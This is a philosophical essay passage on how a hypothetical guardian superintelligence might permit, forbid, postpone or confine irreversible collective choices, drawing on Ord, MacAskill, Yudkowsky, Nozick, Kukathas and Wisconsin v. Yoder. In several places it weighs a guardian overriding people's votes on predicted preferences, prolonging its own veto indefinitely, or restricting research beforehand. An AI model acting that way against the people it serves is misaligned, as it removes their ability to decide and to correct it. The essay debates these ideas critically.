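Critics of prohibition object that it has no natural stopping point. If a guardian may block D, it could also block the party that campaigns for D, then the school that teaches children to admire it. The legal record partly supports them, because Germany's clause protects the federal states, which many free countries do without.

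*Minerva Mills* began when a textile company challenged the government's takeover of its mill. All five judges rejected an unlimited power to amend the constitution. Four of them also struck down a provision that shielded laws with social aims from challenge under the guarantees of equality and freedom, because they held that the balance between those aims and those guarantees was part of the basic structure. The fifth judge, P. N. Bhagwati, would have kept that provision. Within seven years, judges were using a doctrine against destroying the constitution to settle how far social policy may override individual rights.

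Defenders reply that a guardian's ban would cover only choices that end the power to choose. This duty is narrower than keeping every option open, and much more attractive. The guardian would let people pass foolish laws, ruin their economy or persecute heretics, since a later majority could change course. It would also let doctors destroy the last vials of smallpox virus, because people can govern themselves just as well without it.

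The line is still hard to draw in places. Hart imagines a law that fixes engineers' wages forever, which a later parliament could repeal. He then imagines one that allows changes to their pay only with the consent of the engineers' union, and requires the same consent to change that rule. The second law isn't written as permanent, and some lawyers would think it valid, yet it might achieve everything the first was meant to. A world constitution that people could amend only by a unanimous vote of eight billion would work the same way on a larger scale. A guardian would have to look at what people could actually do, regardless of what the text allowed.

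The guardian would also have to deal with risk, because small chances of ending self-rule add up over many decisions, just as a small chance of adopting D adds up over generations. If it acted only when it was certain that a decision would end self-rule, it would probably fail eventually, but if it blocked every decision that carried some risk of doing so, it would soon be running ordinary politics.

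A guardian's strength makes this problem smaller than it is for a human state. Germany lets its constitutional court ban parties that set out to abolish the democratic order, partly because a court may be powerless once such a party controls the army. A superintelligence could safely wait much longer. Often it could let a decision go ahead and refuse only to enforce its permanence, as Mill would have courts refuse to enforce a slave contract. People could adopt an official faith, elect the same party for three centuries or follow an AI's advice on every question. The guardian would step in only to stop machines or officials from keeping power against a later majority that wanted change. The ban would still disappoint people who want D for its permanence, such as hostile powers that will disarm only on permanent terms.

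A rival superintelligence doesn't fit this pattern. Once people have switched it on, the guardian may be unable to undo anything, so it has to act beforehand, based on a guess about what the rival would do. The guardian might have to restrict research, chips and perhaps published ideas long before anyone had voted to build a rival.

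## The case for postponing irreversible choices

A third option is for the guardian to postpone the decision on constitution D. Permitting or forbidding D now would settle the matter with today's knowledge. People who favour waiting think the main trouble with D is that nobody knows whether it is good, and people may know far more later. If the guardian wrongly refuses D this year, it can still allow it next year, but it cannot reverse a decision to allow D.

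### The long reflection and viatopia

The philosopher Toby Ord gave the best-known version of this view in *The Precipice* (2020). He divides humanity's future into three phases. People first reach "existential security", in which the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. They then work out what kind of future would be best, which Ord calls the long reflection, and finally they try to achieve it. In a passage that Robin Hanson quotes in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021), Ord asks them to be sufficiently confident in the broad shape of their aim before each bold step that could lock in much of the future. One of his examples is genetically improving human biology. He doesn't expect them to finish moral philosophy before they act.

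The entry *Long reflection* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as possible, collects estimates of how long this would take, ranging from Ord's "centuries (or more)" to a million years. The long estimates seem less strange when compared with the time humanity might have left. Ten thousand years out of a billion is the same share as seven hours out of an eighty-year life, and most people would spend seven hours on a decision that fixed the rest of their lives.

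Ord also considers whether humanity should lock in just one thing, a rule against lock-in. He finds the idea elegant but would rather delay choices that cause lock-in, or require a very large majority for them, in case people one day have good reason to want an option the rule had removed. He applies this even to deliberate human extinction, though he thinks it unlikely that anyone will ever discover a good reason for it. Postponing such a choice, unlike forbidding it, allows that a later discovery might make it acceptable.

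William MacAskill, who promoted the long reflection with Ord, now prefers a broader idea. In *Viatopia* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, he describes a society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that future turns out to be. He compares it to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground. A viatopia would keep a wide variety of futures possible, and it would have little risk of catastrophe, great wealth, ways of avoiding war, and debates in which better arguments tend to win. MacAskill also wants these arrangements to be hard to overturn, which is a mild form of entrenchment.

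A footnote in the newsletter version, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, gives the exact definition. A society is a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome, where "best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. In this theory, open options are therefore a means to a good outcome. Suppose D had a 60 per cent chance of being a best feasible outcome and would otherwise be worth nothing. A society that had just adopted D would then meet the definition, even though it had no options left. MacAskill's case against adopting D today has to be that nobody can justify such confidence in it. He supports this by pointing to past utopias, nearly all of which look dreadful to later readers.

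He is less definite about when people may commit themselves. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he lists the timing of major decisions among the questions to settle about a viatopia. He sees arguments for making some decisions very early and for delaying those that will guide the whole future as long as possible. He no longer assumes a long wait, because superintelligence could do an immense amount of thinking in a short time. *For A Deep Reflection*, a blog essay defending Ord's idea, suggests that people with AI help might make more progress in a few years than in a thousand years alone.

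### What waiting is worth

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that an irreversible project, such as damming a wilderness river, can be a mistake even when its expected benefits exceed its costs. Delay can be worthwhile even for a planner who is not averse to risk. As Li (2026) summarises the point in *Metis AI*, there is a positive "quasi-option value" in remaining able to act differently when new information arrives. A planner who only averages the possible outcomes leaves this value out and commits too readily.

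Suppose D has a 0.6 probability of being good and a 0.4 probability of being bad. Adopting it yields +100 if it is good and −100 if it is bad. Not adopting it yields 0 in either case.

- Adopting D now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20.
- If people wait until they know the truth, they adopt D when it is good and leave it alone when it is bad. This is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60.
- The ability to learn first is therefore worth 40, which is the loss of 100 that people avoid multiplied by the 0.4 chance that they would have suffered it.
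- If the delay costs *c*, waiting is worth 60 − *c*, so it beats adopting D now only while *c* is below 40.

A guardian that asked only whether D was better than nothing would permit it, because 20 is more than zero. If it compared D with waiting, it would postpone D. Even then, if people lose 2 for each year of delay, they should wait ten years for the truth but not thirty. Waiting is better only because D is irreversible. If people could leave D freely, they would do better to adopt it at once and leave if it turned out badly.

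The figure of 40 is correct only if waiting is certain to reveal whether D is good or bad. Suppose instead that study produces a verdict that is right with probability *q* in either case, and that people follow it. Waiting is then worth 60*q* − 40(1 − *q*), or 100*q* − 40.

| Chance that the verdict is right | Value of waiting | Gain over adopting D now |
|---|---|---|
| 100 per cent | 60 | 40 |
| 90 per cent | 50 | 30 |
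| 80 per cent | 40 | 20 |
| 60 per cent | 20 | 0 |

If the study is only 60 per cent reliable, it is useless, and people who expect no better from moral philosophy have no reason to wait for it. People who think humanity has learned something about slavery or the treatment of women over the past three centuries will expect it to be more reliable.

The example also assumes that people learn by waiting rather than by trying. Much of what people know about political systems comes from living under them, and if that were the only way to learn about D, people would learn nothing by waiting. Letting them live under D's rules while keeping the power to reverse the choice, as in Mill's remedy for the slave contract, would partly solve this problem, though nobody could safely try out a rival superintelligence this way.

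The sum depends on two further assumptions. The first is that nothing terrible happens while people wait, because the sum gives staying outside D a value of zero for all that time. Ord puts existential security before reflection because this assumption could be wrong. The second is that what counts as good stays the same, though people who have waited centuries may judge D by different standards from the people who first asked for it.

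### What people would want if they knew more

A superintelligence might be able to skip the wait. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition". The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, and it would act where those wishes agreed. *Is Optimal Reflection Competitive with Extinction Risk* lists this proposal beside the long reflection as a candidate for the best way to plan humanity's future. The two would give a guardian different tests, because the long reflection requires actual people to think for a long time and then decide, while under Yudkowsky's proposal the AI predicts the result without anyone having to do the thinking.

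He explained the idea with two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. Fred wants the diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who hands him box B goes against his decision but gives him what he wants. Similarly, a guardian might refuse D to people who are voting for it, reasoning that they would reject it if they understood it.

The obvious objection is that this overrides what people choose in favour of what they would choose if they were better informed, even though they never become those better-informed people. If the calculation favoured D, the guardian would also have grounds to impose it on a humanity that had just voted against it.

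Yudkowsky foresaw some of this. He distinguished wishes that a person would readily accept after a short explanation from wishes so distant that the person could not follow the reasoning, and he saw the distant ones as a problem. He also wanted the AI to require more agreement for wishes that would steer the future more narrowly. D narrows the future as far as anything can, so it would require the most agreement.

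The case of Fred is persuasive because he can open the box, see within seconds that the other person was right, and be grateful. A guardian that predicts regret about D could likewise tell people what it knows. If they change their minds, it has no need to override anyone. If they listen carefully and still want D, the guardian must either defer to them or act on a prediction that no actual person has confirmed. The extrapolation therefore seems much more useful as advice than as a verdict. MacAskill similarly told an interviewer in 2018 that it would be reckless to instruct AIs to find out what is right and then do it. He preferred AIs that supply arguments and leave the judgment to people.

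There may also be no single answer to predict. In the 80,000 Hours interview, MacAskill says he is very unsure how far people would converge if they reflected well. Large numbers might reach the same view, or all eight billion might reach different ones. Some would refuse to reflect at all, and believers might use future technology to protect their faith from doubt. If better-informed people would still disagree about D, the guardian can't decide by extrapolating their views and has to rely on people's actual votes.

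### Who pays for the delay

About sixty million people die every year. If D would end ageing or poverty, those who die during a long reflection irreversibly lose everything D offered. Comparing ten thousand years with a billion doesn't help them, because no individual lives through the billion. The worked example obscures this by adding all gains and losses into one sum, as if the people harmed by the delay were the same people who benefited from it.

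MacAskill tells 80,000 Hours that aiming for viatopia may mean getting some of the near-term benefits of AI more slowly, a trade-off he accepts because avoiding lock-in to a very bad future matters more. The trade-off is often milder for a guardian, which can give people a cure for cancer without allowing D. If it postpones D, people lose only what D's permanence would have added. That loss is usually small, except where the irreversible step is itself the benefit, as with eradicating a disease. It could be large for the hostile powers that will disarm only on permanent terms, if they go to war while they wait.

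Hanson, an economist, doubts that anyone could stage a long reflection. He argues that small local choices tend to move together and, within a few decades, add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing this for centuries, he says, would take a world government far more intrusive than one that merely prevented nuclear war. Felix Stocker argued in a 2020 blog post, which Hanson quotes, that many people would have to give up short-term gains and that only authoritarian institutions could make them do it.

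A guardian has the power that Hanson and Stocker thought was missing, which makes the plan both more feasible and more alarming. But they were objecting to a freeze on nearly all lasting change, and a guardian that postpones only choices that foreclose later options would leave ordinary drift alone. Hanson allows that people might slow change in a few areas for limited times. Enough small steps could still bring about something like D without anyone proposing it, and a guardian that looked only for formal proposals would miss this.

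Stocker also asked whether people could eliminate the great risks without first making irreversible decisions. The EA Forum entry develops this into an objection to the plan of making humanity safe first and reflecting afterwards. Making humanity safe would almost certainly require large and permanent decisions about global government or the settlement of space, which are the decisions people were supposed to leave for the reflection. A guardian superintelligence is a clear example, because by the time it can tell people to wait, somebody has already given it power over all of them without a long reflection.

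Waiting could also make people think worse. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* (Larks, 2022) argues that commerce and rivalry put people with mistaken beliefs at a disadvantage, and that without this pressure, the ideas that spread will be those that are pleasant to hold or useful for claiming resources. In an economy that has stopped growing, one person's gain is another's loss, so people have reason to produce moral propaganda instead of honest argument. The essay cites Japan's centuries of isolation, which brought no great intellectual advance that Larks knows of.

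The essay also finds a conflict within the plan. MacAskill's earlier book *What We Owe the Future* treats migration as evidence about which societies are better, but it also suggests limiting each country's population so that none can conquer the rest. If the most attractive countries had to stop admitting migrants, migration would no longer provide that evidence. The essay concludes that people should reflect while they grow and expand, rather than beforehand.

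This is a good argument against a static world, but Ord did not ask for one, and the essay acknowledges that the ban on growth is its own interpretation. People who can trade, compete, move and experiment with constitutions A, B and C have plenty of chances to discover their mistakes. The argument is harder to answer when expansion is the irreversible step. Settling other star systems may be impossible to undo, and a guardian that delayed it for a thousand years would prevent much of what people might otherwise try.

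### When "not yet" should end

Hanson's most serious objection is that the delay might never end. People who grew up amid endless discussion would come to see it as proper, even ideal. If ending the delay required a strong consensus, any small group could prolong it. Stocker asked why people who could sustain a philosophy project for ten thousand years would ever want to stop.

In the worked example, the value of waiting depends on *r*, the chance that people who have learned that D is good will be allowed to adopt it. Even if the delay does no harm, waiting is worth 60*r*, while adopting D now is worth 20. Adopting D now is therefore better if the postponement is so likely to become a ban that *r* is less than one third.

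Some people would accept postponing irreversible choices forever. One reader of MacAskill's newsletter essay proposed that society should never give a final answer to the question of how to live, even eons from now, which amounts to a ban rather than a postponement. A participant in the forum discussion *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* found an everlasting reflection worrying but preferred it to extinction by AI. That comparison is a much weaker argument under a capable guardian, because extinction is no longer the likely alternative.

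The simplest way to end a delay is to set a date in advance. In *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill recommends that major new laws and institutions lapse unless people reauthorise them, for example after 20 years. He cites the precedent of Intelsat, the international project that built the first global satellite communications network. Its members began with interim agreements, opened talks on permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Because the first terms were temporary, countries other than the United States were more willing to join. MacAskill also suggests measuring the period in computation done instead of years. That would suit a world where machines do most of the cognitive work, but a guardian with enough computers could complete the required computation within hours.

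What happens when the date arrives matters more than which date is chosen. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), a summary of an interview about the development of superintelligence, reports that Ord prefers a moratorium to a pause. A pause ends by itself, while a moratorium lasts until society decides that there is a compelling case for lifting it. Applied to D, a pause would let D's supporters get their way by waiting, even if no one had learned anything. A moratorium avoids that, but Ord expects that a long one might come to seem normal and become easier to maintain. He counts this as an advantage when the forbidden thing is superintelligence, but in the case of D it is what Hanson fears.

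The reasons for waiting support postponing a decision until people reach a required level of knowledge, rather than until a set date, provided that the level is short of certainty. In the table, improving the verdict from 80 to 90 per cent accuracy is worth 10, so people should stop studying and decide if the extra study would lose them more than 10. But somebody has to judge how accurate the verdict is. *The Long (Self-)Correction*, an essay arguing that humans are not ready to build very powerful technologies, lists among their flaws that they are bad at philosophy and don't realise how bad. People with that flaw would declare themselves ready too early. If the guardian made the judgement instead, it could prolong its own veto by never accepting that the verdict is accurate enough.

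Requiring a stable consensus leaves the decision to the people concerned instead of the guardian. It rules out panics and fashions because the wish has to last, although how large a majority is needed and how many repeated votes should confirm it are separate problems. But a lasting wish can still be poorly informed. And if MacAskill is right to doubt that people would converge, a demand for near-unanimity would never be met, and the small group in Hanson's objection would have its veto.

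Each condition fails in a different way, so a combination would probably do better than any one alone. The guardian could hold D back until a fixed review date and then let people vote on whether to keep waiting. Before the vote, it would tell them what they still stood to learn and roughly how long that would take. If it could name nothing, ignorance would no longer be a reason for delay, but the guardian might still have another reason to refuse. Knowing that D is good doesn't give one generation the right to adopt it for all the others, and a guardian that accepted Rousseau's argument about children would have to refuse on the review date too.

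## The case for letting groups bind themselves if members can leave

Permission, prohibition and postponement all treat constitution D as something that humanity adopts or rejects as a whole. Confinement would let D's supporters adopt it in a place of their own, which would remove the many objections about people having to live under D without having chosen it. The guardian would only have to keep D from spreading to people who didn't want it and make sure that residents could leave, without judging whether D was good. Outsiders could see how life there turned out before deciding whether to join, though they would learn much less about a version of D that residents couldn't leave.

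### Many communities under one power

Nozick described a world in which anyone could found any sort of community and nobody would have to join one. A community could censor books, regulate sex or share out all income, although Nozick denied that a state may do such things. It could also refuse exemptions, so a kibbutz that pools its members' earnings could require anyone who wanted to keep his wages to leave. A group could therefore fix its rules permanently while every member remained free to go.

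Nozick wanted a central authority to stop communities from seizing one another's people and property, settle their disputes and enforce the right to leave. He argued that this framework should stay voluntary permanently, so people could never turn it into one that forced a way of life on everybody. Although he would let a man sell himself into slavery, he still wanted this one perpetual rule, which excludes D for all humanity. He did not try to work out how to control an authority strong enough to enforce it.

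Under Nozick's framework, people who want their ideal community to exist somewhere can have it, and people who want everyone else to join can try to persuade them. The framework stops only those who would force everyone else to join, whom Nozick called imperialistic utopians. That group would surely include some of D's supporters.

In *The liberal archipelago* (2003), the political theorist Chandran Kukathas bases his theory of the free society on freedom of association. Norton (2003), in *Illiberal groups in a liberal society*, explains that in the title's metaphor, society is the sea and associations are islands, which people may found and move between. Groups get no special rights to protect their culture, but they may run themselves as illiberally as they like. One attraction of the theory is that it offers something even to people who don't care about freedom, because they can live by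 their conscience among others who share it, whether or not they chose their beliefs freely.

Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, turned the metaphor into a story in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard discovers uninhabited islands and gives a free ship to any group large enough to start a colony. He also sets up a united government, UniGov, which bans war between colonies, stops pollution from crossing their borders and blocks broadcasts that a colony doesn't want. Anyone who wants to leave a colony can ask for a free ticket at a UniGov embassy. If the colony uses the slightest coercion to make someone stay, UniGov burns its city and salts its fields.

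To do all this, UniGov must be stronger than every colony, able to detect coercion inside any of them, and entitled to decide what counts as coercion, which effectively makes it a guardian. Alexander doubts that his scheme is practical, partly because the world has no large frontier of empty land. A superintelligence might be able to make room at sea or in space, so confinement could be more feasible with a guardian than without one.

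Kukathas would not welcome the guardian. *Can a Liberal Society Tolerate Illiberal Elements?* (Kukathas 2001) compares two imaginary societies. In the Federation of Liberty, nobody may use force inside another community, even to free people held there against their will. Outsiders need not return anyone who escapes, but they can't go in to look for captives, and the community may jam their broadcasts. Slavery could be lawful there. In the Union of Liberty, a central court enforces freedom everywhere, so it has to impose one understanding of freedom on everybody, and the most powerful groups will probably capture it. Kukathas finds no third possibility and prefers the Federation because he thinks nobody should entrench power, even power to do good.

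Anyone who wants to confine irreversible choices has to reject his preference, because in the Federation a community could adopt D and then stop its members from leaving. His fear of capture is also weaker where the central power is a superintelligence that no faction can bribe or intimidate, but the fear of a single official understanding of freedom is as strong as ever. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?*, on the blog Natural Rights Libertarian, reports that Kukathas made a related complaint that Nozick's central authority would have to tax, which might ruin communities that produce little surplus, and that once it secured the right to leave, it would have to define what that right involves. A guardian with its own factories would not need to tax anyone, but it would still have to define the right to leave.

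### What it takes to leave

A person may be legally free to leave a group but unable to do so. In *Living According to Conscience*, Baccarini and Perhat accept much of Kukathas's aim but argue that a right to leave without coercion is not enough, and that people also need the capabilities to leave.

To be free to leave, members must first know that other ways of life exist and roughly what they are like. Many communities will want to shut out some of this information. In the archipelago, a colony that rejects television can keep all television out. Alexander makes an exception for children. Every child takes a class from a UniGov teacher, who describes the other colonies and explains where to ask for a ticket. Without some such exception, a community could defeat the right to leave by using its right to shut out information.

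Leavers also need somewhere to go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Association* treats the right to exclude people separately from the right to leave, and the two can conflict. If every community turns newcomers away, a person with the right to leave still has nowhere to live, like the young people in Nozick's fable whose only alternative was Mars. UniGov's capital solves this by admitting anyone who asks. A guardian would have to keep its own refuge at a decent standard, or people would stay in communities they wanted to escape.

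Members may also be unable to afford to leave. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada refused to give two expelled members a share of the assets of their Hutterite colony, a religious community that holds its property in common. Someone who has worked in such a place for thirty years may have to start again with nothing. Nozick suggested that people joining a community could write compensation into their contracts, to pay for leaving if it changed in ways they disliked. A community may also have a claim on a member who leaves, for example if she promised to use her expensive training there. It seems fair to hold an adult to a modest debt she agreed to, but hardly fair to charge someone for a childhood education her parents chose.

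If a woman left her group, the guardian could protect her savings and fly her out, but it could not make her mother keep speaking to her without taking away her mother's freedom of association. For many people, losing contact with their mother would be a worse penalty than losing money.

The political philosopher Susan Moller Okin thought these obstacles fall mainly on women and girls. In *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002), she argued that many traditional groups give girls less schooling than boys, marry them off younger and bring them up to see obedience as part of who they are. As a result, the people with the strongest reasons to leave are often the least able to, and some cannot even imagine it. They also have less influence if they stay, because leaders have less reason to listen to members who can't credibly threaten to go. Kukathas (2013), in *Exit, freedom and gender*, agrees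 that the scope of the right to leave depends partly on a person's role and status.

Bhikhu Parekh, another political theorist, thinks Okin asks too much of minorities. In *Varied Moral World*, he reads her as saying that they should generally reform themselves before they receive any group rights, a demand he considers impractical and dangerous. He describes Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands who chose to wear headscarves, partly to reassure conservative parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. In his view, feminists who saw only subordination had misread these girls. A guardian can use both arguments. It would probably be bad at judging from outside which customs oppress women, but it could check whether girls can read, whether they marry before they are adults and whether they control enough money to travel.

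Even a well-funded right to leave may go largely unused. Alexander observes that Americans can move fairly easily to Canada, or to another state with different laws, but few do so for political reasons, because they have homes, jobs, friends and relatives where they are. The right to leave therefore protects people much better from the worst treatment than from ordinary bad government, and a guardian can't assume that competition for residents will keep communities decent.

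### Children and the Amish

Children are the hardest problem for any theory that relies on members' freedom to leave, since they didn't choose to join and can't yet judge whether to go. The U.S. Supreme Court faced a version of this problem in *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972). Three fathers had kept their children, aged 14 and 15, out of school after the eighth grade, although Wisconsin law required attendance until 16. Two of the fathers belonged to the Old Order Amish, a Christian group who live mostly by farming, apart from modern society, and the third belonged to a related church. A county court had fined each father five dollars.

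The Court ruled for the parents. Wisconsin argued that children who later left the community would be ill-equipped for life outside, but the majority found no evidence that they became a burden on anyone. The majority also considered the objection that such parents might deprive their children of an intelligent choice between the two ways of life. It replied that two more years of compulsory schooling would also largely shape a child's religious future, so the state had no neutral option.

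Justice White agreed with the result but found the case close. He wrote that some Amish children might want to be ballet dancers or nuclear physicists, and that a state may properly prepare them for lives their parents would not choose. He was persuaded that children with eight years of schooling could still acquire new skills later, but he would have viewed the case very differently if the parents had refused all schooling. Justice Douglas dissented in part because only one of the three children had testified. He wanted the courts to hear the other two, and warned that a child kept from high school would be "forever barred" from the modern world.

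His own figures count against that warning. He cited a Pennsylvania church that lost 30 per cent of its members and reports of up to 50 per cent elsewhere, so many Amish people evidently did leave. More recent research, summarised in MAP Ministry's *New research shows diversity among US Amish groups*, found that fewer than 6 per cent of young people leave the most traditional groups, against about half in the most progressive. According to the summary, one reason for the gap is that traditional groups live in greater seclusion, which can make the outside world seem distant and intimidating. That should worry a guardian, because a low rate of departure may mean that people are content or that they are afraid, and the guardian can't tell which from the rate alone.

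In 1980, the philosopher Joel Feinberg argued that people can violate a child's rights before the child is able to use them. An infant can't yet choose a religion, for example, but others can violate its right to choose one as an adult, just as cutting off a baby's legs would violate its later right to walk down the street. In his view, parents and the state must hold such rights in trust until the child grows up. He called these rights, taken together, the child's right to an open future. *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future* (Bandman, 2001) calls *Yoder* a test case for Feinberg.

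The idea closely resembles the guardian's duty to humanity and has the same weakness. *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) shows that Feinberg's method gives no reason to favour some future options over others, so it seems to require keeping as many open as possible. No parent could do that, because a child who spends her afternoons at the piano can't spend them at gymnastics. Millum also rejects the comparison with the baby's legs, since amputation wrongs the baby now, even if the baby would never have walked. And he denies that respect for an adult's future decisions can settle what others may do today. If I agree to lend you my pen, it doesn't matter that I would refuse tomorrow, because you are respecting the decision I have made, but a small child has not yet made one.

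A guardian could not choose between an Amish upbringing and an ordinary one by maximising options, because each makes some ways of life harder to enter. Children raised Amish will find it harder to become physicists, while outsiders find it very hard to become Amish. Amish America's *Study* reports that researchers could find only 154 adult converts in nearly a century, excluding those from closely related churches. The Amish numbered about 411,000 in 2025.

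Millum concludes in *No right to an open future* that whatever is sound in Feinberg's claims rests on the child's interests and on other familiar rights. A guardian could use a narrower standard that follows from the right to leave, under which every child should reach adulthood able to do so. She should be literate, aware of the alternatives, unmarried, free of debt, and without any physical alteration that would tie her to the group. Ebels-Duggan points out in *Featured Philosop-her* that even the Amish want their children to choose to live by Amish values. The narrower standard lets parents try to bring this about and only stops them from guaranteeing it.

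### Members who were born there

The Amish baptise people as adults, so those raised in the community take on its obligations only when they are old enough to accept them. That is a good model for D. Founders could raise children under D's rules, but the children would not be bound members until they agreed as adults.

Agreement of this kind is weaker than the founders'. Nozick noted that "don't join" is a more forceful reply to a complaint than "leave", because a person who has settled somewhere gives up a great deal by leaving. Someone born under D never had the chance not to join. She must accept the rules or lose her home, whereas the founders chose to come.

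Suppose 10,000 people found a town under D. A century later they are all dead, and 9,000 of the town's 10,000 current residents want a different constitution. If the guardian enforces the founding charter, those 9,000 must move so that 1,000 can keep the town as it was. If all 10,000 wanted change, they would all have to leave to preserve the terms set by the dead founders. Rousseau's point about children applies to the town as well as to humanity. It would be better to divide the land and let the 1,000 continue under D on their share. A group may set its terms of membership for as long as anyone accepts them, but it has no good claim to hold a territory on those terms forever.

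A community also has a motive to keep its young people in. If half of each generation leaves and hardly anyone joins, each couple must raise four children to keep the population steady. If only 6 per cent leave, a little over two is enough. The guardian therefore can't leave the protection of the young to a group devoted to its own permanence.

### What could be confined, and on what terms

Confinement is acceptable because D then governs only people who accept it. The conditions follow from that.

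- The group does no serious harm to outsiders, who have accepted nothing.
- Every adult can leave, with the knowledge, means and destination that leaving takes, so that staying remains a choice.
- Children grow up able to leave, because nobody can accept D on their behalf.
- The group doesn't gain power over other people, since it could then extend D to those who refused it.

The word "serious" in the first condition has to exclude many kinds of harm. Alexander contrasts a strict principle of harm, which covers violence and theft, with a loose one that also covers whatever weakens the moral fabric of society. Under the loose principle, almost any way of life harms somebody, so the guardian would again have to judge which constitutions are good.

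A group can gain power over others without violence. Crooked Timber's *Thinking About Groups* (2017) describes white residents who agree to shun a black family and any white person who won't join in. Each resident only exercises freedom of association, yet the result can be a stable order much like apartheid. A group can also gain power by growing. The Amish population doubles every 21 or 22 years, according to Live Science's *Amish Population Booms in US*, and at that rate it would equal today's world population in about 300 years. Nobody expects this, and the Amish seek no power over anyone, but a guardian would have to watch a fast-growing group that did seek power.

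A town that wants a permanent AI ruler could probably meet all four conditions. The guardian would have to keep control of the exits and the class on alternatives, because a ruler that ran the schools, the news and the job market might keep residents from ever thinking of leaving. The guardian would also have to limit the ruler's abilities so that it could not extend its rule beyond the town. The residents would then have given the AI final authority over their local affairs, but not over whether they remained its subjects. Some might complain that this falls short of a real handover. The residents also could not expect the deference the Amish received, since the Supreme Court relied heavily on three centuries of Amish history and a new town would have no such record.

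A region that wants to entrench a creed is harder to accommodate, even if the creed is mild. Believers who settle empty land together can easily adopt one, because everyone came for that purpose. An existing region contains people who reject the creed, and moving them, perhaps millions of people, would require a place that could take them all. Nozick thought that a small community may own its land jointly and set rules for it, but that the citizens of a nation do not jointly own theirs. A region is much more like a nation. The guardian could let believers bind themselves in their own towns and congregations, but it should not let them make the creed permanent law for neighbours who already lived there.

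Settlers who leave for another star would be trillions of kilometres from anybody they might harm, but that distance makes the other conditions harder to meet. The nearest star is about 4.2 light years away, so a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would take 42 years to bring an unhappy resident back. For a child born there, the right to leave would be nearly worthless. The guardian would also learn of any dangerous project more than four years late, and by then the settlers might have built something able to threaten everyone else. It could reduce both problems by sending part of itself along and requiring several communities with different constitutions around the same star. People could then leave D for a different form of government without leaving the planet, or at least the star, even if the journey from Earth were irreversible.

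A group that builds a superintelligence outside the guardian's control would fail the test even if all its members agreed freely. Such a system could affect people who never joined, and moving away would not protect a member who changed her mind.

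## Which choices close off the future and which are only costly to undo

Whether a guardian permits, forbids, postpones or confines choices that close off the future, it first has to recognise them, usually before anyone has made them. Constitution D was an easy case because the example stated that nobody could leave it. Real proposals come with no such stipulation, and their supporters and opponents will often disagree about whether they can be reversed.

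### What lawyers and economists mean by irreversible

Every loss is irreversible in the sense that time runs in one direction, as the legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). Someone who plays tennis this afternoon instead of working never gets the afternoon back. A guardian that used this definition to decide what to block would have to block every choice.

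In *The Concept of Irreversibility* (2007), the philosopher Neil Manson separates thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and asks whether each only describes a change or also partly judges it. The thermodynamic sense is nearly as broad as the one in the tennis example, since almost every real process, such as boiling an egg, increases entropy (roughly, disorder). Doctors usually mean damage that they can't repair. Economists mean spending that an investor can't recover, so an advertising campaign is irreversible but buying a bond is not. The same event can be irreversible in one sense and reversible in another. For example, a government that moves its parliament to a new building in the desert can't recover the construction money, but it can move the parliament back.

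Sunstein thinks environmentalists have two narrower ideas in mind. One is option value, the value of keeping a choice open, which is also a reason to postpone D. It justifies what he calls an "irreversibility premium", extra money that people should be willing to spend on precaution. The other is that some losses are distinctive in kind, so that people who mourn an extinct species don't regard money or a different species as its equivalent. This second idea doesn't imply any particular policy, but it affects what counts as getting something back.

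He also argues that permanence alone does not justify precautions. Losing a wisdom tooth is permanent, but we do not need a special principle to guard against it. He suggests that for most changes, the useful question is how much it would cost to reverse them.

In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making* (2013), the economist Aviel Verbruggen describes a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as its absolute end. A change's place on the scale depends on how long its effects last, what it costs to revoke and whether anything can substitute for what people lost. Whether a substitute is adequate depends on whether people value the thing itself or what it does. If a parliament building burns down and workers build an exact copy, the loss is permanent for people who loved the old stones but not for those who care only about having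 a place to hold debates.

A scale like this is more accurate than a division into two classes, but it doesn't show where a guardian should intervene. Most political decisions are at least somewhat hard to undo, but a duty to keep choices open gives a guardian a reason to intervene only near the far end of the scale, where people can no longer undo what they decided.

### Finding a way back

A state of the world is recoverable if some sequence of actions leads back to it. If *x* → *y* means that people in state *x* can reach state *y*, then a choice that takes them from *s* to *t* leaves *s* recoverable when *t* → *s*.

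- The choice is reversible if *t* → *s*.
- It is foreclosing if there is some state *u* with *s* → *u* but not *t* → *u*.

Every choice either closes off part of the future or is only costly to undo. If people can return to *s*, the state they were in before the choice, they can still reach everything they could before, so they have lost no options. If they can't return, they have lost at least *s* itself. A change may be easy to make but hard to reverse. *Hard-to-reverse decisions destroy option value* gives the example of a white cloth, which its owner can easily dye black but not so easily turn white again.

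No sequence of actions can put every atom back in its place, so *s* has to be a description that leaves most things out. For example, Britain could again fit the description "Britain belongs to the European Union," but not "Britain has belonged without a break since 1973." Whoever writes the descriptions therefore decides in advance whether many choices count as reversible. A guardian needs descriptions that cover what people can do and how they govern themselves, not every fact about their history.

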